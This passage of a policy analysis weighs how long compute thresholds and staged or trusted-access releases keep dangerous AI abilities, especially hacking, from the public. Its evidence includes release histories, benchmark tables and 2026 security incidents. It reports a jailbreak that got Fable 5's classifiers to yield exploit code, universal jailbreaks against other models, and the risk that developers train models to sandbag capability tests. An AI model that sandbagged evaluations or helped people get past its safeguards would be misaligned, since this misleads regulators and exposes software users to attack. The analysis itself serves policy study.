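Cheaper chips lower the cost of a training run but don't bring it under the compute threshold, so *a* is smaller than the yearly fall in cost. Published estimates of *a* range from about 3 to 60. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, uses a doubling of efficiency every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year.

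The table applies the formula to three models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute: 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Each result is the number of months until someone could train an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold.

| Yearly gain (*a*) | GPT-4, line at 10²⁵ | GPT-5, line at 10²⁵ | Grok 4, line at 10²⁶ | Grok 4, line at 10²⁵ |
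|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 | 21 | 18 | 43 |
| 6-fold | 5 | 13 | 11 | 26 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no column for 10²⁶ because neither reached it on these estimates. Lowering a threshold tenfold makes it hold about two years longer at *a* = 3, but only seven months longer at *a* = 60.

Some efficiency gains help only large training runs, so costs fall more slowly for amateurs. This does little to prolong a threshold, because the developers just below it are companies with plenty of compute. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. They find that the design helps most in runs above 10²³ FLOP, which is only a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

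### Testing it on real models

Epoch AI also gives each model a score on its index of general ability, with an uncertainty range. Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 are Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 (122–134) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 (144–154) |
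| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 (142–153) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 (146–158) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 (145–155) |

The formula fits GPT-4 fairly well. Gemma 2 27B, the open-weight model that matched GPT-4's June 2023 version a year later, was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's total. The implied value of *a* is 6 counting from GPT-4's first release and 9 counting from the June version, both well inside the published range. Gemma was far below the EU's line, so another model under the line may have matched GPT-4 sooner.

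The formula fits GPT-5 much less well. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. By the formula, that reduction should take 27 months at *a* = 3 and seven months even at *a* = 60. Matching the actual interval would require an efficiency gain of about 170-fold a year.

That number shouldn't be taken seriously, because over such a short period a modest error in the compute estimate produces a very large error in the yearly rate. The implied gain would be 17-fold if GPT-5 took a third of the estimated compute, and about 1,700-fold if it took three times the estimate.

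Second, much of the difference was there from the start. Qwen3-235B came out two weeks before GPT-5, with about a fourteenth of the compute, and scored only four points lower. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B for almost the same score. These differences reflect training choices that companies made at about the same time, so they are weak evidence of how fast methods improve.

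The *C* in the formula should therefore be the least compute anyone currently needs to train the capability, not the amount the first company to reach it used. By that standard, a capability at Qwen3-235B's level could already be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold when GPT-5 appeared, so the threshold delayed it no further. Since nobody knows the minimum compute, estimates based on the leading model's training run should be treated as upper limits.

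### How uncertain the compute figures are

Companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels an estimate "likely" if it should be within about a factor of 10 of the truth, and "speculative" if it should be within about a factor of 30. GPT-5 could therefore be above or below either legal threshold. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is easier to check because its developer, Moonshot, has disclosed that the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the reinforcement learning that followed.

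If *C* is wrong by a factor of *k*, the estimated duration is wrong by ln(*k*)/ln(*a*) years. A tenfold error shifts it by about two years at *a* = 3 and by one year at *a* = 10. This mainly affects outsiders forecasting how long a threshold will last. The law itself relies on the developer's own records, which should be much more accurate.

### What the formula leaves out

**Post-training.** Developers improve a model after its main training run, for instance by teaching it to use tools. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that most such improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. An improvement equivalent to five times the compute shortens the wait by about 18 months at *a* = 3, which would reduce GPT-5's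 21 months to three. High estimates of *a* already include some post-training because they come from the scores of finished models, so making this subtraction with a high value of *a* would count some of the improvement twice.

**Distillation.** A developer who trains on a stronger model's answers gets part of the benefit of that model's training without having to count the compute it used. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in April that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, and that the US government planned to help American companies detect and punish it. The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. FRONTIER's July text counts changes made to an earlier model, but it is unclear whether that includes a new model trained on another company's answers. The version of RAISE that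 New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that were distilled from a frontier model and cost over $5 million. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a company that distils in secret is unlikely to report it.

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if several copies work together. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to rules based on individual models partly because capability increasingly comes from the software around a model and the compute used to run it. Neither counts towards a training-compute threshold. An amateur can't afford to run a model on the scale that a large company can, but may be able to pay for a few expensive attempts at one valuable target.

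The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. FRONTIER's July text covers models made available or used in US commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese developer too, but a fine of up to $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American staff or assets. Neither government could stop people from downloading weights from a foreign website.

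On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), it found that start-ups and large companies were already adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. This could reduce the risk that a Chinese model leaks data or contains hidden faults. It would not stop an amateur from downloading one to commit a crime, and better American open-weight models would give that amateur more choice.

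Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold, so they would fall below it even if every country adopted it. Limited jurisdiction is therefore a smaller problem for today's thresholds than it seems, though it would matter more if governments lowered them.

### The case against thresholds, and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or so before. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Better data,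 post-training and run-time compute all weaken the relationship further. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommends updating them as the field changes, for instance by covering a top percentage of each year's models, and combining compute with other signs of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main defence of these thresholds earlier the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. But they argue that developers know how much they will use before training starts, that it is cheap to measure and difficult to fake, and that small companies and universities rarely have enough to be affected. They would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then test those models to determine what precautions each one needs.

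The models in the table support both arguments. A filter is useful if it catches new abilities when they first appear, and the EU's threshold probably did so for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, the companies can report what they have found and others can prepare. But the EU's threshold did not cover the same level of ability for long. Open-weight models with similar scores were available below the threshold about 15 months after GPT-4's release and less than six months after GPT-5's.

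The California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP seems too high even for a filter. GPT-5 was more capable than Grok 4, but on Epoch AI's estimates only Grok 4 exceeded the threshold. Hooker's percentage rule would not become outdated in this way, because it would always cover the largest new models. But it would not help with a fixed capability, because last year's dangerous model would drop out of the top group while remaining just as dangerous.

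### Lowering the line each year

To keep covering the same capability, a line that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall as follows, depending on *a*:

| Years later | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The burden falls on everyone the law newly covers. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost over $5 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $170,000, which a university department might afford, and a run of 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would cost under $1,000. Within three years, the fastest schedule would require hobbyists to file safety reports.

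A slower schedule would have worked better in the EU, but not perfectly. If the threshold had fallen threefold a year from August 2024, when the Act became law, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by January 2026. That would have covered Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B. It would also have covered any new model trained with as much compute as Gemma 2 27B, which was only about as capable as GPT-4 and which few people would now consider a serious danger. Training compute doesn't measure how efficiently a model uses it, so a threshold low enough to cover efficient new models will also cover many inefficient ones.

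The legislature would also have to choose *a* in advance. If the threshold fell threefold a year while the compute needed fell tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years.

Most current rules make it difficult to lower their compute thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's legislature would have to pass another law. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill's July text would have let the regulator raise the threshold but never lower it. This conflicted with the bill's requirement that the regulator take account of improvements in efficiency, which usually call for a lower threshold. The bill would also have stopped the states from imposing new duties of their own.

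A regulator who wants to watch only the leading models has to raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow, because a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. But FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and the compute needed to cause that much harm falls as methods improve.

Delay has the same effect as setting the threshold too high. Hashim and colleagues report that most of SAFE AI's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold at *a* = 3 and 32-fold at *a* = 10. FRONTIER's July text required a review only every two years, with at least 180 days before any change took effect. Even if the text had allowed the threshold to be lowered, it could have become 16 times too high at *a* = 3 before a correction took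 effect.

### Tying duties to tested capability

A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test of some dangerous ability, such as writing a working exploit, whatever its training compute. Efficiency gains would not make such a rule obsolete. It would also cover distilled models and models improved after training, provided someone tested them in their final form.

Its main drawback is that the result comes only after the model exists, when thieves may already want the weights. SAFE AI would reduce the delay by testing models before the company used them internally.

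Good tests also require specialists, who are scarce. An evaluator who doesn't try hard enough will underestimate what a model can do, and developers have a reason to let that happen. Users of an open-weight model will remove its safeguards and fine-tune it, so the evaluator has to do the same, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A legal threshold based on test scores would also be imprecise. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5's range is 146 to 158 and Kimi K2.5's is 145 to 155, so regulators could not reliably tell whether a rule starting at 150 covered either model. A test of one dangerous skill should be more useful in law than a general index, but developers could train a model to do badly on it.

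The regulator must also decide whom to test, since thousands of developers publish models and few of the models are dangerous. A compute threshold remains useful for this. A fairly low threshold could require only a brief notice and a standard set of tests, and the expensive duties could depend on the results. With a threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a new model no better than Gemma 2 27B would need testing once and could then be left alone. This approach would require more tests, most of which would find nothing, and some efficient models would still fall below the threshold and go untested.

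Testing can't make up for limited jurisdiction, though. A regulator can download a foreign open-weight model and test it within days, but by then everyone else can download it too. Defenders would learn what to expect, but the test wouldn't delay anyone's access.

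## Calculating how long staged release holds

Staged release delays misuse for as long as outsiders have no other way to get the capability. Four events can end the delay. The developer may release the model more widely, someone may leak or steal it, another group may repeat the work from published descriptions, or a rival may publish the weights of an equally capable model. The delay *T* lasts until the earliest of these:

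*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

Nobody knows the four dates in advance, so a forecast needs probabilities. If the events are independent, the chance that the delay still holds at a given time is the product of the chances that each event has not yet happened. Suppose that six months after the announcement those chances are 90% for the developer's own release, 95% for a leak, 90% for a replication and 50% for a rival's release. The product is 38%, while a forecaster who considered only rivals would give 50%. In practice the events are linked, since published methods that make replication easier also help rivals. Links like this put the chance between 38% and 50%.

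### Estimating the four dates

Developers often announce when they plan to release a model more widely, and their past releases also help predict the date. For a closed model, that date alone is not enough to estimate when the public will get the dangerous ability, because safeguards may still block it.

The risk of a leak depends on what the selected users receive. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a copy was public about a week after the announcement. Users who access a model only through a service can't leak its weights, though they can leak a login, which the company can cancel. The risk also grows with the number of users. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance per month of losing a usable login, the monthly chance that at least one of *n* organisations loses one is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. Outsiders have little basis for estimating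 how likely thieves are to get the weights from the developer.

The formula for when a training run becomes affordable also applies to replication, but with a much larger budget than an amateur's. Staged release stops holding once one university group or company publishes its copy, so the budget to use is that of the richest group willing to publish one.

The date of a rival's open release is roughly the date of the original model plus the open-closed gap, plus any time the rival holds back its weights. Such a release ended the delay for DALL-E 2. When several rivals are close behind, the least cautious one determines the date. Politics also affects whether and when a rival releases its weights. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what would happen when a Chinese company matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. A co-founder of Z.ai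 had said this would happen before the end of the year, and Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access. Three contributors put the chance of an open release with little state involvement at 20%, 35% and 45%. All three thought a release to selected partners first was at least as likely, and a fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. A forecast based on the open-closed gap should therefore allow for a rival never publishing its weights.

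### GPT-2: six months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November.

Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size on 22 August, before OpenAI released its own. They had trained it on a reconstruction of OpenAI's data, using about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google provided free. That was far more than an amateur could spend, but anyone could then download the model. Replication therefore ended the delay after 189 days, and the last 75 days of OpenAI's schedule did not extend it.

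The delay may have ended two days earlier, on 20 August, when OpenAI itself released a version with about half as many parameters as the full model. In a Cornell University survey that OpenAI cited in November, people rated the credibility of that version's text at 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model's. If the danger came from convincing text, most of that danger already existed after the August release.

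OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay might have prevented some misuse, but little came to light after the full release either, so there was probably not much to prevent.

### GPT-3: one to two years

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI released it in June 2020 as a closed service with a waiting list, and removed the waiting list in November 2021. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, which it described as comparable to GPT-3, but gave the largest version only to researchers who applied. In July an international group of researchers published BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download but that generally scored lower. A Tsinghua University group followed in August with GLM-130B. Open weights for a model of about GPT-3's size therefore became available about two years after GPT-3.

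Even then, few amateurs could run such a model at home. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB. A leading data-centre chip of the time held 80 GB, so one copy needed at least five chips.

The delay was shorter for less demanding uses. GPT-J, the small model behind GPT-4chan and reportedly the first WormGPT, came out in June 2021 and performed about as well as a similarly sized version of GPT-3. Someone who needed only that level of ability waited 12 months, and someone willing to use OpenAI's monitored service waited at most 17. Anyone estimating the delay has to decide which capability matters, and whether monitored access counts, before looking up any dates.

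GPT-3 cost about 90 times as much to train as the copy of GPT-2, and matching it took about four times as long. The next case breaks this pattern, so a more expensive model doesn't always stay exclusive for longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Partners used the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available and wanted to develop better safeguards before releasing others like it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2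 June.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. These classifiers block clear attacks, ambiguous tasks such as searching for flaws, and many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

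The public had access to Fable 5 for only three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

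Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. When Anthropic later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

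Fable 5's release ended the delay only if users could get around its safeguards and reach the hacking ability underneath. That would take a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one, despite thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the company, the US and UK governments and outside groups. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and it expects someone to find one eventually. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can fix a jailbreak, so the delay may resume afterwards, but it can't resume once a model's weights have leaked.

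Anthropic and several partners are drafting a way to score jailbreaks that is also useful for judging whether a jailbreak has ended the delay. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the technique. The Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

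### GLM-5.3 and its two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview. It said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after selected security partners had tested the model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* both list the model as already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, which started at $18 a month, although Axios reported that only the partners had access during those two weeks. The partners may have had a less restricted version. An amateur could probably use GLM-5.3 under Z.ai's monitoring from the first day, and without monitoring from about 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview.

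Two weeks is short compared with the time American companies take. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai normally releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Rivals can use those months to catch up, so an American company that tests for longer doesn't necessarily delay when everyone gets the capability.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos?

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports these hacking results. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws, and the other two test whether it can exploit them, which is harder and more dangerous.

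| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The model card labels the Anthropic column Fable 5, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the column's CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 seems more likely, because Fable 5's safeguards would probably have redirected many of the tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8.

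GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little, because the best models are within a percentage point of one another. On the two harder tests it was far behind. These scores compare it with models from June and later, but the delay began with Mythos Preview in April. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was about three points higher, so its method may be slightly more generous. If so, GLM-5.3's 54.4% would be about 51% on CAISI's scale if the difference is a fixed number of points, or 47% if it is proportional. Both estimates are close to Mythos Preview's score but below it.

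ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress toward a working attack. In July, US and UK government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Yet Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in Z.ai's tests. A model can evidently score about a third without completing an attack of the most serious kind, so two models with similar scores may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

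Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, maintains that GLM-5.3 crosses Mythos's threshold "by all measures". Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. By 30 October Lambert was nervous about that claim and admitted to not being a security expert, but largely stood by the original argument.

Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months for hacking suggests that GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview. Counting back from 14 August puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of mid-January to mid-February, well before Mythos Preview. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the figure, gives mid-March to mid-April, which would make the two models roughly equal. The first date is the more natural starting point for comparing models, but the second is possible. GLM-5.3 probably came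 close to Mythos Preview without clearly matching it.

Uren (2026) thought the delay had ended even sooner, arguing on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. That was premature if it meant abilities at Mythos's own level, because by AISI's measurements GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was still months behind.

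### How the answer changes the estimate

The table shows how long the restriction on Mythos Preview held under each of these views.

| What ended the delay | Date | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, if someone had broken its safeguards at once | 9 June | 63 |
| Earlier open-weight models, if they were good enough | By 26 June | 80 at most |
| GLM-5.3's weights, if it matched Mythos Preview | About 28 August | About 143 |
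| A later open-weight model, if the gap is six to seven months | 7 October to 7 November | 183 to 214 |

Deciding that GLM-5.3 fell short adds 40 to 71 days. It could add more, because the last row is based on the assumption that open-weight models match a large jump as quickly as they match ordinary progress, which AISI warns against. But progress can also be faster than the average gap suggests. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months through post-training alone, using the same base model, so a forecaster who waited for a larger model would have missed the improvement.

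AISI's measurements of models released up to September 2025 put the gap at 6 to 10 months. A forecaster using that range in April would have predicted an open-weight equal between October 2026 and February 2027. That forecast was reasonable if GLM-5.3 was not an equal, and at least 40 days too late if it was. AISI's newer range of 4 to 7 months, from 7 August to 7 November, covers both possibilities.

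If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the delay was shorter than for GPT-2, even though copying GPT-2 cost only $50,000. Training cost is therefore a poor guide to how long a delay lasts. In 2020 few organisations could afford to match GPT-3, and fewer wanted to give the result away. By 2026 several well-funded Chinese companies were competing to publish the best open-weight model.

How much of the delay Anthropic's restriction caused depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been no delay. If it had instead offered the model to the public as a service with working safeguards, the delay might have been almost as long, ending with the same rival's release. Competitors could have distilled the model, but Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

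### Trusted access

A trusted-access scheme checks who users are and gives approved ones abilities that the public version withholds. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing's members are moving to one of these levels, Specialized Access. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use the models it has that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai, by contrast, planned from the start to lift its restriction after two weeks.

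These schemes let a company sell most of a model's abilities to everyone while keeping its hacking ability for approved customers. The company then has less commercial reason to end the delay, and defenders whom the public version's safeguards would block can still do their work. But a scheme that admits thousands of people is more likely to lose a login or admit an impostor than one with 50 partners. These schemes also don't stop rivals from releasing similar models, so they can prolong a delay only when the developer would otherwise have released the ability before its rivals did.

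### Pre-release review

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models, with no compulsory licence. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model, and the developer and government choose those partners together. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an earlier draft set this access period at 90 days.

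The government's influence extends beyond voluntary measures. Ten days after the order, it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A review can catch a weak safeguard before the public gets the model, which makes it less likely that the developer's own release ends the delay. But it may leave the partners less time. Suppose the review had existed in the spring and postponed Mythos Preview's release to partners by 30 days, to 7 May. GLM-5.3's timetable would probably have stayed the same, so the partners would have had 113 days before its weights came out instead of 143. The partners lose no time if the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own tests.

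The Next Web reported that the framework left out open models. This is the larger weakness, because a rival's open weights were the most likely thing to end Mythos Preview's delay. Including open models would cover American developers who chose to take part, but Z.ai would have little reason to submit a model to the US government. An order like the one of 12 June also wouldn't have worked against GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded the weights.

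## Checking the estimates against hacking in autumn 2026

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August 2026, giving people with a few thousand dollars access to a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at attacking software. Several people had predicted what would happen next, so the three months since are a partial test of their forecasts.

### What people expected

Lambert, who thinks many of the warnings were exaggerated, collected some from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain exploits for almost all software and predicted "chaos". Anthropic was more careful, writing that the consequences "could be severe" and giving no date. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* later forecast that almost anyone with some savings would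 be able to use GLM-5.3-flash, the smaller version, to attack real services day and night with hardly any human involvement.

A few weeks before the events of late October, Lambert estimated that an open-weight Mythos in April would have caused a clear increase in security incidents, but no sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, Lambert pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

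Both sides expected more flaws and more break-ins, so a bad month for security teams does not settle the argument. Settling it requires knowing how much damage attackers did and how skilled they were. The pessimists expect people with little skill to be doing serious damage in many places soon, while Lambert expects defenders to be overworked but most services to keep running.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

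An experiment at Epoch AI provides the best evidence of what an amateur could now do. Mozilla publishes the code for each security fix to its Firefox browser before it ships the update, and describes the change as a routine improvement. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out the flaw and attack users who are still waiting for the update.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe a test of GLM-5.3 that they ran with four colleagues. The model had 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. For each version of Firefox, it got the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. The researchers told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave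 it no more help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or login cookies like those Firesheep copied. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

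An amateur can afford $1,000, but would probably have to spend more. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, and the six successes account for about $6,000 of that. Much of the rest went on preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker might not need that environment, but would still have to pay for failed attempts. The exploits also go out of date. Mozilla released six versions in 40 days, so an attacker who needed a new exploit for each one would spend about $50,000 a year. An amateur could not keep that up for long, though a profitable criminal could.

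Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent about another $100,000, though Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

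The experiment ended once the page had sent the file. A real attacker also has to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and make money from what they steal. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own test, in which Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. But it says that writing the exploit used to be the hardest step to staff, and cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. GLM-5.3 has made writing exploits cheap, but Epoch AI did not test how well an amateur would manage the other steps.

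### Black October

In the week of 19 October, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people online began calling it "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a wave of reported incidents and a debate about whether AI was to blame.

The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, they let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, the security team could not agree on a fix, and the work kept stalling. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif showed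 that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are closed, and the first reports came three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. AI turned a theoretical weakness into a practical one, but open-weight models were not involved in that discovery.

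The public alarm began when the flaws' identifiers leaked online on 20 October. PHP brought its fix forward by a day, to 21 October. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. These closures did harm, but they were precautions and provide little evidence of how many attackers there were.

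At least one person tried to use the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fix. The attacker either found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who knew. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that statement, because the August reports came before the attempt. The attempt does not show whether the attacker used AI.

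The role of AI is even less clear in the other prominent case, a flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw affected every version since 2014 and had the highest possible severity rating. A researcher known as joaxcar found it, along with three similar flaws in the previous month, but it is unclear whether joaxcar used AI. GitLab knew of no attacks when it released the fix on 21 October, but someone did try to use the flaw against Alpine Linux, a project that develops a version of Linux. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) says the project rebuilt its server and discovered that updating GitLab alone had left the flaw open.

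Attackers were already exploiting flaws soon after disclosure before GLM-5.3's weights were public. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* describes a different GitLab flaw, fixed on 17 August, which attackers began exploiting about two days after it became public. Fast attacks in October are therefore weak evidence that people were using GLM-5.3.

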